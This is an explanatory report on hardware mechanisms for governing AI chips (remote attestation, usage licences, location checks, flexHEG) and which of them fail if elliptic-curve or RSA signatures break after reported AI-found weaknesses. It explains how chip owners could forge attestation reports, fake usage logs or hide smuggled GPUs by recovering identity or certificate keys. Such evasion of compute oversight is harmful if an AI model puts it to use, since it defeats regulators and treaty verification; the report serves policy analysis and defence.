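# Which hardware-enabled AI governance mechanisms fail if public-key cryptography breaks

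## How AI chips are to be governed and where cryptography comes in

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into an AI chip, or attached to one, that reports on how the chip's owner uses it or limits that use. AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The most common example in the literature is the H100, made by the US firm Nvidia. Governments and researchers want these mechanisms used to enforce export controls, to check that companies obey domestic rules, and to let rival states verify compliance with a treaty.

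Most of the proposed mechanisms depend at some point on a digital signature, a mark that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone can check. The signatures in today's chips are safe only as long as certain mathematical problems remain hard to solve. A large quantum computer would solve them, and a new method for ordinary computers might. On 2 December 2026, three US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), a news report for The Record, adds that officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". If signatures failed, some mechanisms would fail too and others would keep working, depending on what each mechanism signs and who checks the signature.

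### Who proposed the mechanisms, and for what

AI chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because they are physical objects made by a handful of companies, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, notes that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Rules for these chips would therefore leave nearly all other computing unaffected. The report defines hardware-enabled mechanisms broadly, including network cards and switches as well as features that a manufacturer could add to existing chips by changing only the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip.

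Aarne, Fist and Withers introduced the idea under the name "on-chip governance mechanisms" in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Their first application was export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but once a chip has left the country, officials have no reliable way to learn who holds it. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. The US Commerce Department had already asked in October 2023 for technical features that might justify exempting some chips from the controls. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, took up that request in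 2024, proposing chips that need a licence to run and limits on how many chips can exchange data at high speed.

Domestic rules raise a different problem, which is verifying how much computation went into training a model. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and regulators rely on the developer to report the total. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found nothing in EU, US or British policy that provides an independent technical way to check such figures. A chip that counted its own operations and signed the total could provide that check.

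Verifying treaties places the greatest demands on the hardware, because each side suspects the other and neither wants inspectors reading its models. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a design called flexHEG, which puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the "guarantee processor", through which all data to and from the chip must pass. The guarantee processor would act as a trusted third party that could certify that a developer trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing anything else. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss how flexHEG could be used in agreements between states, starting with the steps beyond engineering that would be needed before rival states trusted the devices.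 *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and that verifying rules on data-centre AI looks possible within a few years given a serious effort.

### Five mechanisms, and which of them exist

In remote attestation, a chip sends a distant party a signed report identifying itself and the software it is running. This feature is already sold commercially. Ansari, drawing on RAND's account, describes how Nvidia's H100 carries keys fused into it at manufacture, starts up only with signed firmware, and produces attestation reports. Nvidia built this for cloud customers who want to keep their data from the cloud provider. A regulator would need more from it, because the chip's owner would be the suspect and would have physical access to the chip and plenty of time to tamper with it.

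A usage licence is a signed message that lets a chip run for a set amount of time or computation. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its owner gets another. Intel already sells licences, under the name Intel On Demand, that unlock features of its processors. Licences issued by a regulator for AI chips exist only as designs.

In a location check, servers at known places send the chip a challenge, time its signed reply, and work out the farthest away it could be. This mechanism is moving fastest. IANS reported in *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) that Nvidia will require non-US "neocloud" companies, which rent out AI computing, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for Commerce Department audits. Congress is also considering the Chip Security Act, which would mandate location checks, according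 to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

A usage log is a lasting record of how much work a chip has done. Current AI chips count their operations for debugging, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that the user can reset the counters. A log that a regulator could use would need counters that the owner cannot reset, which are still at the research stage for AI chips.

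Proofs about training are evidence that a developer trained a model in the way it declared. In a scheme that the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, firmware periodically saves a snapshot of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and computes a fingerprint of each snapshot. Inspectors later check the developer's account of the training against those records. Developers could also use zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. Neither approach has been used outside research.

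FlexHEG would combine most of these functions in one device, but it has not been built as a product either. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo, expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms and still listed FlexHEG among those that require research and development.

### Proving that a chip ran 1,000 hours

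Suppose a regulator asks how long a chip has run this year, and the chip sends a message reporting 1,000 hours. The owner controls the cable, the server and the building, and wants the regulator to receive a report of 10 hours instead. Six tools affect whether the owner can deceive the regulator.

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a message of any length into 256 bits, and changing "1,000" to "1,001" alters about half of them. Nobody can feasibly find a second input with the same output, since trying inputs one by one would take around 2<sup>256</sup> attempts. So if the regulator files the hash in January, the owner cannot substitute a different message in June. But a hash does not show who computed it, so the owner can write "I ran 10 hours" from the start, hash that message, and send both.

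A symmetric tag prevents a chip's owner from forging the chip's messages by using a secret key that the chip and the regulator share. The chip computes the tag from the key and the message, and the regulator repeats the calculation and compares the results. An owner without the key cannot produce the right tag for a forged message such as "I ran 10 hours". But anyone who can check a tag can also make one, so the regulator could forge messages, as could an auditor or a foreign government that was given a key to check them. An owner accused of exceeding a limit can therefore always claim that the regulator wrote the message.

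A public-key signature uses two keys. The private key creates the signature and stays secret, while the matching public key can only check it, so the chip's manufacturer can publish it. RSA, one of the two main families of these signatures, works the same way with small numbers as with large ones. In a small example, the public key is the number 33 with the exponent 3, the private key is the exponent 7, and the hash of "I ran 1,000 hours" is 4. The chip computes 4<sup>7</sup>, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The regulator computes 16<sup>3</sup>, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the hash.

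To forge a signature, the owner needs the private key, 7, which is easy to find here because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. The owner computes (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, then looks for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20, which is 7. If the hash of "I ran 10 hours" is 5, the forged signature is 14 (the remainder when 5<sup>7</sup> is divided by 33), and it passes the regulator's check because 14<sup>3</sup> divided by 33 leaves 5. Real RSA keys use numbers of 2,048 bits or more, which no published method can factor on existing computers. In the other family, elliptic-curve signatures, the private key is a number *d* and the public key is the point *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a publicly known fixed point on a curve. Computing *Q* from *d* is quick, but computing *d* from *Q* is hard. In both families the public key determines the private key, which stays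 hidden only because calculating it takes too much computing.

The regulator still has to know that a public key belongs to a real chip and not to a laptop imitating one. The manufacturer therefore signs a certificate stating that a certain public key belongs to a certain chip. The key that signed the certificate may itself be certified by another key, and so on up to a root key, forming a certificate chain. The regulator stores one root public key and can check any chip the manufacturer has sold by following the signatures down.

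A root of trust is the part of the chip that all its other protections depend on. It typically consists of the fused-in identity key, which the chip uses to sign statements about itself, and the first code to run at power-on, which checks the firmware's signature before letting it start. The root key is separate and stays with the manufacturer. Without a root of trust, the owner could load firmware that counts 10 hours instead of 1,000 and have the genuine key sign the result. The signature would be valid even though the count was wrong, because a signature proves only which key signed the number.

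The owner could still resend an old message. For example, in March the chip signs an accurate report that it has run for 1,000 hours. By December it has run for 6,000, but the owner sends the March report again. To prevent this, the regulator includes a nonce (a value used only once, such as 58213) in each request and accepts only a signature that covers both that nonce and the hours.

### Why designers chose signatures

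Checking a digital signature requires no secret key. O'Gara and colleagues recommend keeping chips' public keys in a registry so that a verifier can match each report to an ownership record. A thief who copied that registry could not forge reports as long as the signature scheme remained secure. Any number of parties can check the same report without gaining the ability to fake one, which is important when those parties are rival governments.

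With licences the roles reverse, and the regulator signs while the chip checks. The chip needs only the regulator's public key, stored in memory that nobody can alter. An owner who opened the chip and read all its contents would find nothing that would help forge a licence. If all chips instead shared one symmetric key, an owner who extracted it from one chip could forge licences for all the others. Giving each chip its own symmetric key would limit that damage, but the regulator would have to guard a database of all the keys.

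| Use of a signature | What it vouches for | Who holds the private key | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | The chip's identity and software | The chip | Regulator or cloud customer |
| Location check | The reply to a timed challenge | The chip | Server at a known place |
| Usage log | Hours or operations counted | The chip | Regulator or auditor |
| Usage licence | Permission for a set amount of work | The regulator | The chip |
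| Firmware | That the software is genuine | The manufacturer | The chip |

Proofs about training fit this scheme less neatly, because hashes do much of the work in some designs and pure mathematics in others.

When the chip itself signs, it holds a private key that can be stolen, and the literature mainly discusses physical theft. O'Gara and colleagues explain that an owner could fake a chip's location by reading out its private key and loading it into another chip elsewhere. To prevent physical theft, Petrie and colleagues would have the enclosure wipe its signing key at the first sign of intrusion. Wiping the key doesn't help against a mathematical break, because the attacker computes the private key from the public one without touching the chip. The registry that made checking convenient then becomes a list of keys to attack. Repair may also be slow. Ansari, citing an industry consortium,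 notes that when a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes obsolete, the remedy is to replace the hardware.

### Authenticity and secrecy

Cryptography can provide secrecy and authenticity, which news reports tend to conflate. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message. Signatures and tags show that the message came from the holder of a certain key and that nobody has changed it since. If a chip reports that it ran for 1,000 hours, the regulator loses nothing when the report is sent unencrypted, provided the chip really sent it. O'Gara and colleagues accordingly treat authentic results as the main requirement for hardware-enabled mechanisms, with confidentiality as a further concern.

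Much of the attention in December 2026 went to secrecy. Matishak and Martin reported that the National Security Agency had urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. The move is urgent because an eavesdropper who recorded encrypted traffic years ago can read it once the method breaks, and no later repair makes it secret again. A broken signature method lets an attacker forge messages in someone else's name, though it does not expose old traffic. A smuggled chip could then pass for one in an approved data centre, or a forged licence could unlock a thousand machines. A regulator who replaces the signature method before anyone exploits the break can go on trusting new messages.

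## Deciding which algorithms count as broken

The signatures a regulator must replace depend on how the mathematics behind them fails. A large quantum computer would break RSA and every standard elliptic curve. A new method for ordinary computers might break only elliptic curves, or only those with short keys. The weaknesses that AI companies reported to the US government in 2026 look like a partial failure of elliptic curves. But no official has named the algorithms, so anyone assessing a chip has to partly infer which ones are broken.

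### What a quantum computer would break

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could factor large numbers, which breaks RSA, and recover *d* from *Q* = *dG*, which breaks elliptic-curve signatures. His algorithm turns both problems into a search for a period, the number of steps after which a sequence repeats.

The small RSA key with the number 33 shows how a period reveals the private key. An attacker picks a number, say 5, and divides its successive powers by 33. The remainders are 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20, 1 before they repeat, so the period is 10. Because 5<sup>10</sup> leaves a remainder of 1, the number 33 divides 5<sup>10</sup> − 1, which equals (5<sup>5</sup> − 1) × (5<sup>5</sup> + 1). Since 5<sup>5</sup> leaves a remainder of 23, the two expressions in brackets leave remainders of 22 and 24. The number 22 shares the factor 11 with 33, and 24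 shares the factor 3. The attacker then knows that 33 = 3 × 11 and can compute the private key. Some starting numbers, such as 2, don't reveal the factors, and the attacker has to try another.

The period for a 2,048-bit RSA number is far too long for an ordinary computer to find by stepping through the sequence. A quantum computer can put a huge range of exponents into superposition, a combination of states that it processes together, and compute all their remainders in one pass. Measuring the result at this point would give only one random remainder. Shor's algorithm therefore first applies the quantum Fourier transform, which makes most of the useless outcomes cancel out. The measurement then yields a number from which an ordinary computer can work out the period.

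To attack an elliptic-curve key with Shor's algorithm, the attacker computes *aG* + *bQ* for many pairs of numbers *a* and *b*, where *G* is the curve's base point and *Q* is the public key. Since *Q* = *dG*, where *d* is the private key, the result equals (*a* + *bd*)*G*, which stays the same whenever *b* rises by 1 and *a* falls by *d*. Finding that repeating pattern reveals *d*. This works on any curve, so it breaks P-256, P-384, P-521 and Ed25519 (a 256-bit curve signature common in newer software). Longer keys help little, because the work grows roughly with the cube of the key length, so doubling the length makes the attack only about eight times as much work.

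Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, estimated in 2025 that a quantum computer with fewer than a million error-prone qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in under a week. The elliptic curves in use today would probably be broken earlier, since breaking them takes fewer qubits by current estimates (Wang, 2026, *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*). Nobody knows when such a computer will exist, but the usual assumption is five to ten years (Segal, *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*). The US government was already preparing for it before the AI discoveries. *The Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition* (LaMacchia, Campagna and Gropp, 2025) cites an official estimate of $7.1 billion for moving systems other than the most sensitive national-security ones to new algorithms. An executive order of June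 2026 set a 2031 deadline for replacing signatures on the most important systems (Matishak and Martin).

### Why hashes and symmetric keys lose less

Well-designed hashes and symmetric ciphers have no known period for Shor's algorithm to find. The best general quantum attack on them is Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, which searches *N* possibilities in about √*N* steps. It can therefore find an *n*-bit symmetric key in about 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> steps, while an ordinary computer needs about 2<sup>*n*</sup>. An algorithm has *x* bits of security if attacking it takes about 2<sup>*x*</sup> steps. A 256-bit key drops from 256 bits of security to 128, which is still far beyond any feasible attack. A 128-bit key drops to 64 in theory, but Grover's steps have to run one after another, and sharing the search among 100 machines makes it only ten times faster. Encryption Consulting, a security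 firm, notes that the US timetable for retiring vulnerable algorithms leaves out the cipher AES-256 because Grover's speed-up is so modest.

How much strength a hash loses to a quantum computer depends on the attack. A developer who has already filed the hash of a training record may later want to substitute a false record with the same hash. For an *n*-bit hash, finding one takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts on an ordinary computer and 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> with Grover's algorithm, which is 2<sup>128</sup> for SHA-256. A developer who plans the fraud before filing has an easier task, because any two records with the same hash will do. Finding such a pair, called a collision, takes about 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> attempts on an ordinary computer and 2<sup>*n*/3</sup> on a quantum one, or 2<sup>128</sup> and about 2<sup>85</sup> respectively for SHA-256. The quantum collision attack also needs memory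 for about 2<sup>85</sup> entries, so the saving is theoretical, but a designer who is still worried can switch to a 384-bit hash.

### What officials and companies disclosed

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) issued the warning of 2 December 2026. Their *Joint Statement on Recent Advances in Cryptographic and Cybersecurity Capabilities* (2026) linked the discoveries to AI models' new ability to solve open problems in mathematics. The agencies said that the government was bringing chip designers and manufacturers into the effort to upgrade, but did not say which algorithms were affected, how much strength those had lost or what an attack would cost.

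The NSA went into more detail in guidance it published the same day for operators of classified and military networks and their suppliers. Valsorda (2026) quotes the main passages in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. The NSA says operators should record which algorithms their systems use and check in particular for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, for EdDSA (the signature family that includes Ed25519) and for pairing-based cryptography, which uses special curves and appears in some mathematical proofs about training. It also lists two older methods that most systems have already dropped, DSA and outdated forms of Diffie-Hellman. Operators updating their certificate systems should use at least 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 for root keys, though in a footnote the NSA accepts 2,048-bit RSA where old equipment requires it. Matishak and Martin note that the agency did not say in the guidance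 that anyone had broken the listed algorithms, none of which it currently approves for these networks.

On 3 December, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian cryptographic standards, told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning algorithms designed to resist quantum computers (NIST, 2026). It remained confident in its own post-quantum standards after assessing research that Anthropic had reported. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, observes that this assurance seems to concern Anthropic's published work and not the private disclosures. Soghoian adds that NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring today's algorithms but did not say whether RSA or P-256 was affected.

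On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were "in the underlying mathematics" and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. A mathematical weakness is worse for chips than a faulty implementation, which a manufacturer can often correct while keeping the same algorithm. It exposes even chips that implement the algorithm perfectly. Both companies are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum algorithms in the first half of 2027.

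The two companies also said that these weaknesses are unrelated to papers that Anthropic published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind the post-quantum signature ML-DSA. *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers found the attack in those papers would take far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical. ML-DSA therefore remains unbroken.

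### Why suspicion fell on 256-bit curves

Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The NSA's list covers P-256 by exclusion and Ed25519 by naming its family. Most pairing-based systems also rely on groups of about 256 bits. RSA is not on the list. Valsorda infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would pose no significant threat until someone built a machine to run it, and the agencies reported no progress on such machines. To explain the assurance that there is no "immediate and widespread" threat, Valsorda suggests that the attack may be barely practical and too expensive for most organisations.

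In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) draws a different conclusion from the list. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the agency would have made the same choices with or without a new attack. Hurst suspects that officials are pressing for speed mainly because they know how slowly government systems change. For example, the White House told federal agencies to adopt DNSSEC, which uses signatures to protect the internet's address directory, by December 2009, and NIST can still find federal domains without it.

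Hurst's explanation accounts for the NSA's preference for P-384, but not fully for its tolerance of 2,048-bit RSA. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that NIST rates P-256 and 3,072-bit RSA equally, at 128 bits of security. By those ratings, 2,048-bit RSA is weaker than P-256, and it isn't on the NSA's approved list either. Yet the NSA accepts it in old equipment while telling operators to look for P-256. Garrett, a security developer who disclaims expertise in cryptography, also offers an innocent explanation. Some old equipment may support only 2,048-bit RSA, while the NSA may know of none that supports P-256 but not P-384.

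Garrett finds further evidence in Google's plans for Chrome. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that from 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting P-256 keys that certificate authorities use to sign other certificates. Chrome will still accept 2,048-bit RSA for that purpose, which suggests to Garrett that P-256 is now the weaker of the two. P-256 may still be stronger than 1,024-bit RSA, which Chrome rejects, because Chrome will continue to accept P-256 keys that identify a single website. Google might simply be following the NSA's guidance, in which case its plans add little independent evidence. But the distinction between keys that sign certificates and keys that identify one site applies equally to AI chips. Someone who forged a manufacturer's certificate could authenticate any number of nonexistent chips, while someone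 who forged a chip's identity key could imitate only that chip.

Other clues are second-hand. Soghoian recounts that the security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256 was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They use it for any attack that beats the expected strength, including attacks that need too much computation for anyone to run. On 7 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) summarised a New York Times report based on unnamed sources. According to the report, Anthropic found a flaw in elliptic-curve cryptography in October, and OpenAI largely reproduced the result in November. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026), which summarises the same reporting, states that the flaw affects one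 version of elliptic-curve cryptography and needs no quantum computer.

The evidence on RSA is more reassuring. Steve Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA suggests AI systems have made no progress on factoring. The main opposing view came from Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who said officials had briefed the company. In a post quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), Prince advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Shostack's *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (2026) reports that he later backed off and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

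Confirming that an algorithm is broken may take a long time. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA has already shut down the AI companies' research on cryptography. The agency has proposed security clearances and a "first look" at findings for any future work.

### How much strength the curves may have lost

*Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) emphasises that no public paper explains what has happened to P-256. The only specific figure comes from *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (2026), in which the mathematical consultant Cook reports speculation that a new algorithm weakens elliptic curves but not RSA. An elliptic-curve key of *N* bits would then give only *N*/3 bits of security, instead of the *N*/2 long assumed.

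The figure *N*/2 comes from the best published attack on well-chosen curves. An attacker computes *aG* + *bQ* for many different values of *a* and *b* until two combinations give the same point. If *aG* + *bQ* = *a′G* + *b′Q*, then *d* = (*a* − *a′*) / (*b′* − *b*), with the division done modulo the number of points in use. An *N*-bit curve has about 2<sup>*N*</sup> points, but two combinations match after only about 2<sup>*N*/2</sup> attempts, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 are more likely than not to share a birthday.

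On a 256-bit curve, the published attack takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. If the speculation is right, the new one takes about 2<sup>85</sup>, or roughly seven trillion times fewer. Cook thinks that computation might still cost between $10 million and $1 billion. A 384-bit curve would fall from 192 bits of security to 128, the level cryptographers had expected from a 256-bit curve. The table compares these figures with the effect of a quantum computer.

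| Algorithm | Bits of security against published attacks on ordinary computers | If the *N*/3 speculation is right | Against a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-256, Ed25519 | 128 | about 85 | broken by Shor's algorithm |
| P-384 | 192 | 128 | broken by Shor's algorithm |
| P-521 | about 260 | about 174 | broken by Shor's algorithm |
| RSA, 2,048 bits | 112 | 112 | broken by Shor's algorithm |
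| RSA, 3,072 bits | 128 | 128 | broken by Shor's algorithm |
| SHA-256, collisions | 128 | 128 | about 85 |
| Symmetric key, 256 bits | 256 | 256 | 128 |

The speculation fits Garrett's reading of Chrome's plans, since 85 bits falls between NIST's security ratings for 1,024-bit RSA (about 80 bits) and 2,048-bit RSA (112 bits). But that range is wide, so many other figures would fit too.

In 1997 the cryptographer Victor Shoup proved that any method that only adds points and compares them needs about 2<sup>*N*/2</sup> steps. An *N*/3 attack would therefore have to exploit something particular about elliptic curves, such as the coordinates of their points. Such an attack might affect some curves more than others, and researchers might improve it. If they lowered the exponent to *N*/4, P-384 would have only 96 bits of security. For this reason, Valsorda treats P-384 and RSA as temporary substitutes.

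Wang is more confident about P-384, on the theory that the NSA has known of the weakness since 2015. That year, the agency removed P-256 from its approved list and required 192 bits of nominal security from elliptic curves, but only 128 from RSA. If curves really provide *N*/3 bits, P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA are equally strong, which would explain the uneven requirement. A decade of secret study would also explain why the NSA still trusts P-384. But this evidence is circumstantial. The NSA publicly attributed the 2015 change to progress in quantum computing, and its previous list already required P-384 for top-secret information.

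For judging AI chips, two cases cover most of this uncertainty. In the first, 256-bit elliptic curves fail while P-384 and RSA hold for now. In the second, a quantum computer or further mathematical progress breaks all RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. No one has publicly shown that hashes, symmetric tags with long keys or ML-DSA would fail in either case.

### Four questions to ask of any mechanism

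A broken algorithm in a chip doesn't necessarily give the chip's owner a useful way to cheat, but a chip that uses a strong algorithm can still depend on a weak one elsewhere. Four questions help determine whether the owner can cheat.

1. Which signature must be false for the cheat to work? An owner who ran a chip for 1,000 hours and wants to report 10 needs a false signature from the chip, or a false certificate for an invented chip. An owner who wants to keep working after a licence expires needs a false signature from the regulator. Some cheats need no forgery at all. If the regulator does not know that a chip exists, its owner can simply leave it out of the report.

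2. Which algorithm and curve makes that signature? The answer has to cover every key in the certificate chain. A chip that signs with P-384 gains little if its manufacturer certified it with a P-256 key, because an attacker who recovers the manufacturer's key can issue a certificate for a new P-384 key. Valsorda warns that authentication becomes secure only once a system no longer trusts any vulnerable key.

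3. Where does the checking key sit, and can anyone change it? A regulator who checks reports on a server can install a new key and a new algorithm by updating the software. A chip that checks licences or firmware may hold the key in permanent memory and the algorithm in fixed circuits. Hurst advises buyers to ask vendors how to change the algorithm that verifies firmware, and to find out before signing a contract if the answer is to replace the board. Even when a device accepts a new root key, it remains exposed until it stops trusting the old one. Older hardware may offer no good alternative. Garrett notes that most TPMs (security chips that store a computer's keys) more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256.

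4. What barrier remains that does not depend on cryptography? A forged report of 10 hours may contradict the data centre's electricity use or what an inspector sees on site. A forged licence is useless if the owner has no way to load it into the chip. The strength of such a barrier depends on who controls it, and an electricity meter that the owner can tamper with adds little.

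## Remote attestation when a chip's identity key is recovered

Most mechanisms built into AI chips depend on remote attestation, because a regulator can trust a usage count or a location reply only if it knows that a genuine chip running approved firmware produced it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six ways for states to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They think the method built into the chips could eventually have a smaller margin of error than the other five, which are network taps, sensors, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The chip-based method relies on secure boot, in which a chip refuses to start firmware without a valid signature, and on Confidential Computing, which protects data in use from the server's own operator. Both rely on public-key signatures, so someone who recovered the right private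 key could forge attestation reports that passed every check. The false claims they could put in those reports depend on whether the key belonged to a chip or to its manufacturer.

### How a GPU proves what it is

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), a white paper from Nvidia, describes how the company's H100 AI chip, a graphics processing unit (GPU), proves its identity. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of the same system, adds detail on the certificates. With a regulator as the verifier, the exchange would go as follows.

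1. The regulator generates a nonce of at least 128 random bits and sends it to the GPU.
2. The GPU collects its measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and settings. A report has 64 records for them.
3. The GPU puts the nonce and the measurements into a report and signs it with its attestation key.
4. The regulator checks a chain of five certificates. The GPU's fused-in identity key signs the certificate for the attestation key. A "provisioner" key at Nvidia signs the certificate for the identity key, and certificates for the GPU model and for Nvidia's root complete the chain. The regulator uses its own stored copy of the root certificate, in case the owner has tampered with the copy on the server.
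5. The regulator asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of these certificates.
6. The regulator downloads reference values, which are Nvidia's lists of hashes for approved firmware, and compares them with the measurements.

Attestation relies on more than the chip's signature on its report. Nvidia signs the reference values under a separate certificate chain. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists what its verifier checks, shows that the company also signs its answers about revocation. A regulator who leaves the checking to Nvidia's online service receives the verdict as a signed token. Replacing only the chip's signature would leave the other three open to forgery.

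If public-key cryptography broke, a regulator could still be sure which firmware a measurement stood for, because measurements are hashes, but could not be sure that the measurement came from the chip. D'Onghia and Lioy (2026) conclude in *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* that recording firmware hashes at start-up needs only a hash function with a longer output, such as SHA-384, while remote attestation also needs a new signature algorithm.

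### The report from the server's main processor

A GPU's report covers its own firmware and settings, but not the program that the server's main processor (CPU) gives it to run, so verifiers usually ask for a report from the CPU as well. On servers that combine Intel CPUs with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the verifier checks both reports before trusting the machine, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Intel's system, TDX, isolates a virtual machine (a software-defined computer within the server) from the server's operator. It also produces a signed report, called a quote, on the software loaded into the virtual machine. AMD's equivalent is SEV-SNP.

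On Intel processors, a dedicated component signs the quote with an attestation key. *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a system for running AI on protected CPUs and GPUs, explains that the Provisioning Certification Key certifies this attestation key. Intel's quotes have generally used ECDSA, the standard elliptic-curve signature method, with the 256-bit curve P-256. A regulator should confirm the curve for each generation of processor, because the curve determines whether the CPU's half of the evidence can still be trusted if a weakness affects only 256-bit curves.

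AMD uses a shorter chain. According to the IETF, an internet standards body, each signing key belongs to one physical processor at one firmware level, and its certificate leads through an intermediate certificate for the whole product family to AMD's root. Debian's *fake_certs.go*, a test file from a software library for checking these reports, uses RSA for AMD's root and intermediate keys and ECDSA for the processors' keys. The cloud-security company enclaive says that an alternative signing key, which AMD can load into a processor, uses the P-384 curve.

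Nvidia's GPUs use 384-bit elliptic-curve identity keys, according to Nertney. For the GB200 NVL switch system, which links GPUs together, Nvidia lists ECDSA on P-384 with SHA-384 for every part that signs measurements. One published Nvidia certificate for signing reference values carries a signature made of two 384-bit numbers, which suggests that keys higher up the chain also use P-384.

| | Nvidia GPU | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
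|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the report | ECDSA, P-384 | ECDSA, generally P-256 | ECDSA, P-384 |
| Signature certifying the key that signs reports | ECDSA, P-384 | ECDSA, generally P-256 | RSA |
| Signatures higher in the chain | ECDSA, probably P-384 | ECDSA, generally P-256 | RSA |
| If only 256-bit curves fail | holds | fails | holds |
| If an attacker can run Shor's algorithm | fails | fails | fails |

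If only 256-bit curves failed, a forger could fake the Intel quote and claim that approved software was directing the GPU. The GPU's own report would still be trustworthy, so the forger could not invent a GPU or misstate its firmware. But the fake quote would be a serious problem for a regulator who wanted to know what a developer had trained, because the evidence about the training program comes from the CPU. On an AMD server, the CPU's evidence would also remain trustworthy.

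These conclusions cover the chips' own certificate chains, but the services that check the reports need the same scrutiny. Intel's online service, for example, itself checks the quote but forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia and relies on the signed token Nvidia returns. If either company signed its tokens with a P-256 key, a forger who recovered that key could fake the result without breaking any chip's signature.

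### Impersonating a real chip

A GPU sends its identity certificate when a verifier starts an attestation, and Nvidia also supplies these certificates through an online service. Each certificate contains the chip's public key, which an attacker with a large quantum computer could use to calculate the private identity key. Past attackers had to extract such keys from the hardware. Nvidia destroys all its own copies of the private key during manufacture, but that would not prevent this attack.

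The identity key can certify any attestation key, so whoever holds it can sign a report containing any measurements. The owner of a registered GPU could run altered firmware that ignored a usage limit and report the approved version. Or the owner could smuggle the GPU abroad and use an ordinary computer in the approved data centre to sign reports as that GPU. In both cases Nvidia really made the chip, so the regulator's count of chips would still be right. Each GPU has its own identity key, so a smuggler would have to recover 2,400 keys to hide the removal of 2,400 GPUs.

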